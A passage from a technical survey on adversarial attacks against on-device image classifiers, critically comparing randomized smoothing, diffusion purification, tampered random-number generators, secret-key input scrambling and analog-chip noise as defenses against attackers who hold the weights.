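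Retrying helps the attacker mainly on pictures where the vote is close. If 70% of noisy copies get the right label, a vote over 100 copies picks the wrong label only about once in 100,000 times. If 55% get the right label and the rest all get the same wrong one, the vote is wrong 13% of the time, and an attacker who tries 20 times has a 94% chance of at least one wrong result. A device that abstains on close votes would turn nearly all of these errors into abstentions.

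Freezing the noise also helps less against an attacker who holds the weights than these results suggest. The attacker can change the picture slightly before each new try, or find a change that works on a private copy of the model and then submit the changed picture once.

### What knowing the draw is worth

Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against frozen and random versions of three defenses. With randomized smoothing, the attack did about equally well against both versions once the vote included five or more noisy copies. The same was true of a defense that adds noise to a picture and then nudges it toward pictures that the network scores as likely. They conclude that the robustness of these defenses comes from averaging and from cleaning up the picture, not from randomness.

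The result for DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, was less clear. It kept 67% accuracy with one fixed seed, 83% when it alternated between two seeds, and 88% when fully random. Three seeds were enough to match the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues take this as evidence that the denoising provides most of the robustness.

That conclusion relies on a weak attack. An accuracy of 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered pictures, and later attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 46%. The jump from 67% to 83% is suspicious too, because an attacker who knows both seeds can compute both gradients and average them. The test probably measured how poorly the attack worked against changing noise.

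*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports a better test, using a version of DiffPure with a smaller denoising network. The attack was PGD with 20 steps at the usual budget of 8/255. It averaged over 10 samples when the attacker didn't know the noise. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Noise that the attacker knows | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
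| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

When the attacker knew all the noise, measured robustness fell by almost two thirds, to 16.80%. That figure is an upper bound, and the attack was short, at 20 steps.

The two studies may also have fixed different parts of the randomness. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as the only random part of DiffPure, but the standard version also adds noise during denoising. If their seed fixed only the initial noise, their attacker lacked the denoising noise, which is more useful to an attacker.

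Diffusion purification is more exposed than smoothing because it usually bases its answer on a single draw. Hiding the draw can help even if the attacker has a short list of possible draws. In a small one-step test of the same purifier, an attacker who averaged over 128 possible draws raised the loss much less than one who knew the actual draw.

A defense can keep some robustness even when the attacker knows all the noise. Training the diffusion model on attacked images raised accuracy both when the noise was hidden from the attacker and when all of it was known. With hidden noise, the full DiffPure model's accuracy under the 20-step attack rose from 55.96% to 62.11%.

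### Fixing the draws on purpose

If the owner can read the draws anyway, a developer might choose them in advance, ship them with the app and take a vote over them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* proves that this can work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the random classifier's average error when the attacker makes the best possible change to each picture without knowing the draw. The developer picks a margin $\eta$ below one half and a small failure probability $\delta$, then fixes

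$$t = \frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|A|}{\delta}$$

draws, where $|A|$ is the number of altered versions of a picture that the budget allows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the vote's error under attack is at most

$$\delta + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-2\eta}.$$

The proof starts with a picture on which no allowed change makes the random classifier err with probability above $\tfrac12 - \eta$. For any one altered version, the chance that most of the $t$ draws give the wrong label shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows. If $t is large enough, the sum of these chances over all altered versions is still small. The same list of draws therefore very likely works for every allowed change at once, so the bound also covers an attacker who has read the list.

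The best guarantee for a vote still allows about twice the random classifier's error, and a vote can actually err that often. If a random classifier errs half the time on 20% of pictures and never on the rest, its error is 10%, but a vote may fail on all of that 20%. A vote can also do better. If the random classifier has a 30% chance of error on every picture, a large enough vote is always right.

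The number of draws is a bigger problem. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an attacker can change each of 3,072 values by any whole number of levels from −8 to +8, so $|A|$ is about $17^{3072}$ and its logarithm is about 8,700. With $\eta = 0.25$, the formula requires 14 million draws. A tighter calculation reduces this to about 70,000, which still means running the network 70,000 times per picture.

With far fewer draws, the theorem gives no guarantee, and an attacker can overfit to the list. The early attack on random resizing did this with its 21 fixed patterns.

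Lucas and colleagues point out that the smoothing certificate also no longer applies once the attacker knows the fixed noise. Suppose that 60% of all possible noisy copies of an altered picture would get the right label. A vote over 100 copies with fresh noise would be wrong about 1.7% of the time. An attacker who knows the 100 noise patterns in advance can search through many altered pictures for one on which the vote is wrong.

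"Distributional Adversarial Loss" also includes an experiment with far fewer draws, using networks in which most first-layer filters are random and never trained. Eleven adversarially trained networks with fixed filters, combined by a vote, kept 63.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. A single network that drew fresh filters for each of 30 votes kept 62.49%, only about half a point less. The true robustness of both systems is probably lower than measured, because AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, left higher accuracy than 20-step PGD.

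### Choosing the noise

An owner who can set the seed can search for one that makes the vote fail. If 60% of a picture's noisy copies get the right label, the search takes about 60 seeds on average. If 90% do, fewer than one vote in $10^{22}$ fails. A 64-bit seed has only about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, so probably none of them makes the vote fail.

Controlling the noise itself gives the owner much more power. If 90% of copies are labeled correctly, one random noise pattern in ten causes an error. The owner can find such a pattern in about ten tries and add it to all 100 copies, which all get the same wrong label. If the app checks for repeated noise, the owner can instead draw about 1,000 patterns and keep 100 different ones that cause errors. Each is an ordinary sample of Gaussian noise, so testing any single pattern would reveal nothing unusual.

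In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied a more covert version of this attack, in which the attacker tampers with a victim's random number generator to make smoothing report a false certified radius. They targeted PCG64, the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work.

PCG64 produces random 64-bit whole numbers. To turn one into a Gaussian value, NumPy uses 8 bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign, and the rest for the position within the slice. The attack with the largest effect changes only the sign bit. Its crudest form makes every negative value positive, and a milder form does this to every fifth negative value. Another attack changes the bits that choose the slice, which moves some values toward the center.

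With a noise strength of 0.25, making all the noise values positive brightens the noisy copies by about 51 levels on average, and the milder form of this sign change brightens them by about 10. The vote therefore applies to a brighter picture than the one the user wants to certify.

Dahiya and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. They also ran the randomness tests that NIST recommends for cryptography on sequences of a million bits. A good generator should pass each test at least 980 times out of 1,000.

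| Change to the noise | Radius overstated by more than half | Largest overstatement | Frequency tests passed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every negative value made positive | 28% of pictures | 81 times | 0 |
| Every fifth negative value made positive | 9% | 18 times | 299 |
| Values moved inward, strongest version | 26% | 41 times | 0 |
| Values moved inward, mildest version | 7% | 6 times | 309 |

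An overstated radius matters because attacks become much easier beyond the true radius. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, an attacker found an adversarial example 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius.

The "81 times" figure is the maximum over all the pictures. Because 10,000 copies can't certify a radius above 0.80 at this noise strength, the true radius for the picture that produced it must have been about 0.01 or less, which means its vote was nearly tied. The same attack reduced the number of correctly classified pictures from 374 to 314, which a developer who monitors accuracy would probably notice.

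The attack by Dahiya and colleagues is easier to detect than their paper's summary suggests. They say that the NIST tests miss their attacks at default settings, but the 81-fold version failed the frequency test every time on a million bits. The two mildest versions escaped detection only on sequences of up to about 100,000 bits, and the noise for one copy of a CIFAR-10 image uses nearly 200,000.

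Dahiya and colleagues' main recommendation, that developers also test the noise after the conversion, still makes sense because the NIST tests check raw bits, but smoothing needs Gaussian noise. They found that no single test of this kind caught every attack reliably, and recommend using several on about 100,000 values. An attacker who owns the phone has less need for stealth than the one they studied, since nobody else may be checking the phone's generator.

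### Where ordinary software gets its seeds

Machine-learning software normally uses pseudo-random generators, which compute a whole sequence from one seed. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines how common libraries choose that seed. PyTorch usually takes it from the operating system's pool of unpredictable events, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the clock. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, while its TensorFlow version draws a number from one to a billion. JAX requires the developer to supply a seed, and an app that supplies a constant would make the same draws on every phone.

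None of these four offers a cryptographically secure generator, whose output nobody can feasibly predict without knowing its internal state. An attacker can also guess a seed that was set from the clock. In one of Prabhu and colleagues' examples, knowing a server's start time to within 10 seconds leaves about 10 million possible seeds, few enough to try them all. An attacker who owns the device may not need to guess, because they may be able to read the generator's memory.

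Researchers have also started to treat the seed as a target in other areas. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026) studies seed control as an attack on watermarks in language model text.

It is unclear how much of this affects products today. Dahiya and colleagues call randomized smoothing an industry standard, but neither they nor Lucas and colleagues name a deployed product that relies on random inference for robustness.

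### Protecting the draw, or doing without it

A server could supply the seed, but if the seed reaches the phone before the picture is final, the owner can run ordinary PGD against that draw. To prevent this, the app could first send a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short fingerprint that commits the owner to that picture without revealing it. The server would then send a fresh seed and limit the number of tries. This would restore most of the protection of drawing the randomness on another person's device, but the app would no longer work offline.

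It would also work only if the app used the seed and reported the true label, and an owner who controls the code can fake both. To check the answer, the server would need the picture and have to repeat the computation, so it might as well classify the picture itself.

Some processors have an enclave, an isolated area meant to keep its contents safe even from the operating system. Prabhu and colleagues note that PyTorch can take its seed from inside such an enclave on Intel processors with SGX. But protecting the seed isn't enough if the network runs outside the enclave, because the device's owner could replace the noise on its way to the network. Dahiya and colleagues warn that attackers could alter random numbers as they travel between a computer's components, and say that critical systems may also have to protect the code that shapes the noise.

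To rule out such changes, the enclave would have to add the noise, run the network and count the votes. It would also have to limit retries. Running a network 100 times per picture inside an enclave could be slow, and neither paper measures this. (Physical noise from an analog chip has no seed to read, but the owner can still retry.)

RNGGuard, a tool by Prabhu and colleagues, replaces insecure random functions while a Python program runs. Its simpler mode increased the time for one round of ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds. RNGGuard can protect a developer from a badly designed library, but an owner who controls the program can remove the tool.

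Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, both in products and in tests. If a defense uses randomness, they want its developers to also test a deterministic version. A deterministic model also allows a simple check for gradient masking, in which the evaluator chooses up to six directions around a picture and tests a grid of points along them. They ran this check on a defense that keeps only a network's largest activations. The grid search found 95% of the pictures known to be vulnerable, while PGD with one starting point found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%.

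For an app on the attacker's own device, a deterministic model is usually the better choice. It has no random draw to protect, and an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same picture again. The weight holder can attack it with ordinary PGD, so its robustness has to come from the network, such as through adversarial training. A fixed vote may add some robustness, but developers should test it against an attacker who knows every draw, because such values are hard to keep secret. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defense adds the same random numbers to every output, and an attacker can recover them by subtracting the output expected without them.

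## Input transformations with a secret key

A defender can also scramble every image with a fixed secret key. The developer trains the network on scrambled images, and the device scrambles each new image the same way before classifying it. An attacker who has the weights but not the key can't tell which pixel goes to which input of the network, so the attacker's gradients are matched to the wrong pixels.

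Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed transforming inputs with a secret key as a defense in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, they kept only the key secret.

In a made-up example, a network computes its score for the right label by multiplying three scrambled inputs by 3, −2 and 1 and adding the results. The key sends pixel C to the first input, A to the second and B to the third. The attacker changes each pixel by one level to lower the score:

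| Attacker's guess about the key | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2 | +1 | +3 | −6 |
| No scrambling | +3 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Right about A, with B and C swapped | −2 | +3 | +1 | −6 |

An attack that ignores the key fails, but one with a partly correct key can work as well as one with the right key, because projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the signs of the gradient.

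### Scrambling within blocks

Shuffling pixels across the whole picture destroys the shapes that a network needs, and accuracy on pictures that no attacker had altered was 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet. In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) therefore shuffled only within small blocks. (AprilPyone's name also appears as AprilPyone MaungMaung.) A block of 4 × 4 pixels has 48 values, with three colors per pixel, and they shuffled every block in the same pattern.

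The same two researchers compared three methods in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020):

- **Pixel shuffling.** The key sets a new order for the values in each block.
- **Bit flipping.** The key picks half of the positions in the block, and the defense replaces each value $v$ there with $255 - v$.
- **FFX encryption.** The key again picks half of the positions. A cipher that preserves the number format, set by a password, turns each value there into a number from 0 to 999, which the defense then scales back to the usual range.

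With 4 × 4 blocks on CIFAR-10, the networks were 92–93% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 95.45% for an ordinary network. The attacker had the weights but ran PGD through the scrambling with a wrong key. Under this attack at 8/255, the FFX network was 91.48% accurate, compared with 46.44% for an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, its accuracy under attack was 71.43%.

### Counting the keys

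For a block with $n$ values, pixel shuffling has $n!$ possible keys. Bit flipping and FFX encryption have

$$\binom{n}{n/2} = \frac{n!}{(n/2)!\,(n/2)!},$$

not counting the FFX password. The numbers grow quickly with the size of the block:

| Block | Values | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 924 |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 1.2 × 10⁶¹ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸⁸⁴ | 4.5 × 10²²⁹ |

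An attacker with the weights can test a key by checking whether it makes the network accurate on a few labeled pictures. Testing all 924 bit-flipping keys takes almost no time. Even testing all 480 million shuffling keys for the small block, with ten pictures per key, would take under six days on a machine that classifies 10,000 small pictures a second.

An attacker cannot try all $48!$ keys, but the actual number may be much smaller because the key is the seed of a pseudo-random generator. A 32-bit seed gives only 4.3 billion patterns, regardless of block size.

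A large number of possible keys also doesn't help if attacks using a wrong key still succeed. With 16 × 16 blocks, bit flipping has more than 10²²⁹ keys, yet PGD with a wrong key succeeded on 98.98% of images. In a block that large, the network's small filters process many different flipping patterns, so the network probably learned features that work under almost any key.

### Attacks with guessed keys

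AprilPyone and Kiya also tried several attacks designed for their defense. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with 4 × 4 blocks:

| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random key search, tested on a batch of pictures | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| Gradients averaged over 30 random keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Substitute model trained with the attacker's own key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |
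| Step-by-step key search | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
| Inverse transformation with the key from that search | 3.87% | 78.22% | Not reported |

In the inverse transformation attack, the attacker scrambles the picture with a guessed key, runs PGD on the scrambled version, and unscrambles the result. For pixel shuffling and bit flipping, this is the same attack as ordinary PGD through the scrambling, because reordering or flipping values before a step and undoing it afterward gives the same step and leaves the limit on each value unchanged. The last two rows are therefore nearly identical, and the last one adds little evidence.

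Averaging gradients over keys also works badly as an attack, because a keyed network is accurate under only one key and the average over wrong keys doesn't match the gradient of the deployed model. EOT defeated random resizing, by contrast, because the network was accurate under all the random patterns, so their gradients had much in common.

### Searching step by step

The step-by-step search starts with a random key. It swaps two positions, measures accuracy on 128 pictures, and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. Ten rounds over all 1,128 pairs take about 1.4 million classifications, or two and a half minutes at 10,000 a second. Ten rounds were enough to defeat bit flipping, even though it has 32 trillion possible keys.

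The search for the shuffling key started much further from the correct key, because a random shuffle puts only one value in the right place on average, while a random bit-flipping key is already right at about half of its 48 positions. Fixing one more position may not change the label of any of the 128 pictures, so the search can miss the improvement. An attacker could detect smaller improvements by measuring the loss instead, or escape dead ends by sometimes accepting a worse key. The 3.70% is therefore weak evidence that the key is hard to find.

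FFX encryption's result may be due to gradient masking. The cipher maps neighboring brightness levels to unrelated values, so that 100 might become 731 and 101 become 58, and a gradient is then of little use for predicting the effect of a small change. AprilPyone and Kiya report no attack that uses the correct FFX key, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from keeping the key secret.

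Designers of locked computer chips face the same problem with nearly correct keys. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) describes an attack called AppSAT that stops once it finds a key that gives the right output for most inputs, instead of continuing to search for the exact key. The paper concludes that wrong keys must be useless, not just different from the right one.

### Learning a way around the key

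Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke pixel shuffling without looking for the key at all. Write the defended model as $f_\theta(Px)$, where $P$ is the secret reordering of each block. The attacker keeps the stolen weights $\theta$ fixed, puts a new linear layer $A$ in front of them, and trains only that layer on ordinary labeled pictures:

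$$\min_A\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(Ax),\, y)\big].$$

For a block of 48 values, $A$ is a table of 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers. A reordering is such a table with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so the secret $P$ is one possible solution. Gradient descent can adjust all 2,304 numbers a little at a time, so the attacker no longer has to jump from one complete key to another. The resulting table doesn't have to be a valid key, as long as the network correctly classifies pictures transformed with it.

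Rusu and colleagues then ran PGD on $f_\theta(Ax)$ and tested the resulting images on the defended model. Accuracy fell from 97% to 0% at both an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They call the method parametric bypass approximation.

The same attack should work against bit flipping if the new layer can also add a constant, since $255 - v$ is a linear function of $v$. An attack on FFX encryption would need a learned lookup table instead. Nobody seems to have published that attack, or an independent attempt at the step-by-step key search.

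An attacker without the weights or the key could still do far more damage than the first tests suggested. Changes that Rusu and colleagues computed on an unrelated, adversarially trained network reduced the shuffled model's accuracy to 27.72%. One likely reason is that shuffling inside a block doesn't affect a change that brightens the whole block evenly, so broad, smooth changes remain intact whatever the key.

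### A transformation that is harder to imitate

Rusu and colleagues also designed a keyed defense of their own, LINAC. For every picture, it trains a small network for 320 steps to output the color at each pixel position. The activations in the network's middle layer, 256 numbers per pixel, then replace the picture as input to the classifier. The key is a 64-bit seed that sets the small network's starting weights and the order of the pixels during training.

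The defended classifier was 93.08% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. With 100,000 wrong keys, each tested on 100 pictures, accuracy averaged about 30% and reached 57% at best. The classifier therefore keeps some accuracy with a wrong key, although the 57% is partly luck because it is the highest of 100,000 results from such small tests.

Each figure below is the accuracy left when an attacker uses the strongest of four attack methods for each picture:

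| Where the attacker computes the changes | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten substitutes with guessed keys | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| One adversarially trained network | 39.20% | 71.92% |
| All 23 substitute models together | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| Learned bypass layer | 35.32% | 61.23% |

The model with the bypass layer was 95.35% accurate on ordinary pictures and 0% accurate under attack, so the stolen classifier isn't robust. The attack transfers imperfectly to the real system because one simple layer approximates LINAC less closely than it approximates a shuffle. A better approximation would probably lower the real system's 35.32% accuracy under attack, which is already below the 46% that plain adversarial training reached in 2017. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust. LINAC roughly doubles the computation of a very large classifier, which rules it out for most phones.

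### Several keys

An attacker who can submit pictures doesn't need the key, because the system applies it for them. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) responded to this weakness by taking a vote among models with different keys. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found that combining models wasn't enough and added randomness. Their system has four keyed models and averages the outputs of either three or all four of them, chosen at random for each picture. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

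| System | Unaltered pictures | Gradient attack without the keys | Square, a query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyed model | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% |
| Average of four | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% |
| Average of a random three or four | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% |

The random choice has only five possible outcomes, but that is enough to disrupt the Square attack. An attacker could average repeated queries, as others have done against noisy features, but Iijima and colleagues don't report testing this. Their defense's 76.29% accuracy under the full AutoAttack is higher than that of any adversarially trained model they list, but those models don't depend on keeping a key secret.

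They also measured accuracy under a gradient attack when keys leak. It was 95.65% with one of the four keys known, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four. Splitting the secret therefore helps if an attacker can get only one part of it, but on a phone all four keys would be stored in the same app.

### One key per device

In 2023, MaungMaung and two colleagues made the defense easier to train on ImageNet by starting from a public network and retraining only its first and last layers. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier defense. The new version can also use one of five keys, picked at random for each picture. The attacker lacks both the keys and the retrained layers, so the test no longer covers someone who holds all the weights. The attacker trained substitutes with other keys, and the attack's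 success rate rose from 8.46% with one key to 14.77% with five, with no sign of leveling off.

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, propose giving every phone or car its own key and its own network. Their best model, a vision transformer, was 83.40% accurate on unaltered pictures and at least 78.76% accurate under attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The attacker had the public network that the defended models were trained from and could train copies with guessed keys, but didn't use the target's weights.

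Those weights could matter a great deal here. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and multiplies each by a matrix $W$. Since

$$W(Px) = (WP)\,x,$$

a network with the first layer $WP$ and no scrambling gives exactly the same answers as the keyed one. An attacker with the weights could keep all the other layers and retrain only the first one on ordinary pictures, much as Rusu and colleagues did. MaungMaung and colleagues don't report trying this.

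Training for each key also took 15 hours on four data-center graphics cards, so giving a million phones their own keys would take 60 million card-hours. LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights, cut the training time from 60 to 20 card-hours per key. But with LoRA, the substitute attack left only 51.56% accuracy with 4 × 4 blocks and 0.73% with 16 × 16 blocks.

If the drawbacks were acceptable, giving each phone a separate key would limit the damage when one is compromised. *Sitatapatra* (2019), an early keyed network, was designed for the same purpose. Someone with access to one copy can still find adversarial examples for it, but those examples should not work on copies with other keys. The nudity filter on Android phones had no such protection, because every device used the same classifier. How well separate keys work depends on how the inputs are scrambled. *On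 the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (2022) found that FFX encryption and large blocks effectively weakened transfer.

### A key that stays on the server

In their first paper, AprilPyone and Kiya assume the model runs in the cloud and the provider keeps the key there. The attacker then never sees a scrambled picture, and the provider can limit the number of queries.

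Google has deployed a defense against attackers who hold the weights. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a network whose weights Google had published. Gmail uses Magika to recognize file types and send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled the network 90% of the time and left the file usable.

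Retraining the network and keeping the new weights private helped less than one might expect. Attacks computed on one substitute network succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, and training more substitutes brought the success rate close to that of an attacker with the real weights. Nasr and colleagues then developed a stronger defense, which they compare to earlier cryptography-based work on blocking transfer. Against the new production model, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. They aimed only to stop the network from being the weakest part of Gmail's defenses, and the result depends on secrets that stay on Google's servers.

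### A key that ships with the model

AprilPyone and Kiya also suggest self-driving cars as a use for a key that the provider stores. But a car or phone that works offline has to contain the key, and its owner can look for it. Even if the key is well hidden in the code, the owner can work it out from scrambled pictures. The owner can submit a picture in which the 48 values of a block are the numbers 0 to 47 in order, then read the scrambled values that reach the network. The new order of the numbers is the key. For bit flipping, a black picture is enough, because the flipped positions turn white. For FFX encryption, the owner needs all 256 brightness levels, which fit into four CIFAR-10 pictures with a different level in each block.

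With the key, the owner can run ordinary PGD on a network that has had no adversarial training. Accuracy would probably fall to around the 0.26% that Iijima and colleagues reported with all four keys known. Secure hardware could protect the key only if it also hid the scrambled image from the owner. Even then, the owner could run a query attack like the one that reduced the single keyed model's accuracy to 0.43%.

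A privacy tool for language models had a similar weakness. In *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026), the user's device applies a secret transformation to disguise text before sending it to a server. An attacker who runs a copy of the transformation on chosen inputs can see what it adds, find the roughly 64 directions in which those additions lie, and remove those directions from intercepted traffic. Any copy produced by the same recipe as the victim's will work. According to the paper, these conditions are ordinary when a transformation ships to the user.

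### A fixed secret and a fresh draw

A fixed key and a fresh random draw both hide something from the attacker, but with a fixed key, the attacker gains nothing from submitting the same input again. A keyed transformation can also scramble the input much more than random resizing does, because the network has to work under only one pattern.

The drawback is that the network learns that pattern, so the weights contain information about the key, which the bypass attack exploits. A fresh random draw happens after training, so studying the weights cannot reveal it. A leaked draw also affects only one prediction, while a leaked key affects every picture until the developer trains a new network. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract, and a key built into the weights meets neither condition well.

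Changing the key for every picture is a standard remedy when encryption is used only to hide images. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, recommend it against attackers who have both the original and the scrambled version of some pictures. A keyed classifier can't use a new key for each picture, because it works only with the keys it was trained on.

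Fresh shuffles are also vulnerable, because shuffling moves values without changing them. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) attacks a system that hides a language model's internal values by reordering them differently for every query. The attacker collects many shuffled outputs, puts them back into a common order, and solves linear equations for the weights. This recovers the weights in shuffled order, without the attacker learning any of the secret permutations.

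## Noise from analog chips

Analog chips compute with electric currents that vary slightly from one run to the next, so they provide randomness without a secret key or random seed. A key or seed must be stored on the device, where the device's owner may find it.

### Multiplying with currents

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying lists of inputs by tables of weights. A digital chip has to keep fetching the weights from memory, which takes time and energy. In analog in-memory computing, the multiplication happens inside the memory. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, which is a measure of how easily current flows through it. The devices form a grid called a crossbar. The chip applies the inputs as voltages $V_i$ to the rows, each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance $G_{ij}$, and the currents in each column add up:

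$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\, G_{ij}.$$

For example, a column with two devices of 50 and 120 microsiemens and inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts should produce a current of 10 + 12 = 22 microamperes. If the chip set the first device to 53 microsiemens instead of 50, that error raises the current to 22.6 microamperes in every run. Fluctuations in the devices and the readout circuits add a different error each time, so one run might give 22.5 and the next 22.8.

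*ASSERT* (2026) models this noise with a formula based on measurements of several physical chips:

$$y = x\,(W + \epsilon_W) + \epsilon_Y.$$

Here $\epsilon_W$ is the noise in the weights, which is stronger for larger weights, and $\epsilon_Y$ is the noise in the outputs. Part of the weight noise arises once, when the chip writes the weights (programming noise), and the rest changes with each multiplication.

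Analog noise looks attractive as a defense because it takes no extra computation. The programmed weights also differ from chip to chip, so someone who steals the weight file doesn't know the exact weights of any particular chip.

Chip designers, however, regard the noise as a defect. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to reduce its effects, including error-correcting codes and spreading each number over several devices. Any protection that comes from the noise will probably shrink as the chips improve.

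### The IBM experiment

Earlier studies had only simulated the effect of analog noise on attacks. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) measured it on an IBM chip that can hold about 4.2 million weights. The chip uses phase-change memory, which stores each value in the arrangement of a material's atoms and, according to IBM Research, keeps it when the power is off.

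They retrained a small CIFAR-10 network with simulated weight noise, so that it would tolerate the chip's errors, and compared five platforms:

| Platform | Errors during inference | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original network in software | None | 88.42% |
| Retrained network in software | None | 87.80% |
| Simulated digital chip, 4-bit weights | Rounding | 86.56% |
| Software model of the analog chip | Simulated noise | 84.85% |
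| Analog chip | Physical noise | 84.31% |

PGD and two query attacks, Square and OnePixel (which changes only a few pixels), all succeeded least often on the analog chip. The retrained network also resisted attacks better than the original, even in software. This agrees with *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2024).

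The comparison slightly favors the chip because the attacker computed the pictures for it on the software model, which has the same kinds of noise but not the chip's exact weights. For each of the other four platforms, the attacker computed the pictures on the platform itself.

Lammie and colleagues also count only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack. A noisy chip can look more robust if it misclassifies the most fragile pictures beforehand, because they are then excluded, as in Gao and colleagues' example. But Lammie and colleagues' chip was only 4 percentage points less accurate than the original network, so this exclusion probably explains less than 5 points of any drop in the attack's success rate.

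### Fixed noise protects as well as fresh noise

To find out which noise mattered, Lammie and colleagues switched on one source at a time in the software model. They set each source's strength so that it lowered accuracy by 5%, then ran PGD. Noise in the outputs protected the network better than noise in the weights. They suggest this is because weight noise, unlike output noise, depends on the input. The real chip has both kinds of noise, and its robustness fell between the two.

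Noise drawn once, at programming, protected the network as well as noise drawn repeatedly. A network with fixed noise is an ordinary deterministic network with slightly different weights, so unpredictability from one run to the next can't be the main reason for the protection in this test.

One possible reason is that the attacker computed the adversarial images on one set of programming errors and the test used another, so the gradients came from a slightly different network. An attacker who can measure the target chip can remove this mismatch. The paper doesn't specify whether the two sets were the same. If they were, either the altered network was itself harder for PGD to attack, or PGD was too weak.

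As the chip's conductances drifted in simulations of aging, accuracy dropped from 87.06% to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week, while the attacks tended to become less successful. Random transformations showed a similar trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### An attacker who has the chip

In a hardware-in-the-loop attack, the attacker runs the target chip while computing the adversarial example. For a single crossbar, split the weight noise into a fixed programming error $P$ and a part $N_t$ that changes with each run $t$:

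$$y_t = x\,(W + P + N_t) + \epsilon_{Y,t}.$$

Repeated measurements average out $N_t$ and $\epsilon_{Y,t}$ and leave $W + P$, the effective weights of that particular chip. Lammie and colleagues sent 2,000 random inputs $x_b$ through each crossbar, recorded the outputs $\tilde y_b$, and looked for the weights that fit them best:

$$\hat G = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b=1}^{2000} \| G x_b - \tilde y_b \|_2.$$

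This gives quite precise estimates. Each column has up to 256 weights, so if the inputs and the noise in one output both have a standard deviation of 1, ordinary least squares would estimate each weight with an error of about $1/\sqrt{2000-256} \approx 0.024$.

For each PGD step, they ran the picture through the chip and recorded the input to every layer. They then computed the gradient in software from the recorded inputs and the estimated weights. Like BPDA, this method approximates only the backward pass.

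On 1,000 test pictures, this attack fooled the analog chip more often than pictures computed on the software model did, but less often than the same kind of attack fooled the digital chip. The study therefore shows some robustness against an attacker who has the hardware, although it gives these results only as curves, not as accuracy at a standard budget.

Lammie and colleagues don't describe averaging gradients over repeated runs, so each step seems to have relied on a single noisy run. They also left the step size at the attack software's default, which may be too large for the noise to cancel out over many steps. The remaining robustness may therefore be due to a weak attack.

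### Earlier simulations

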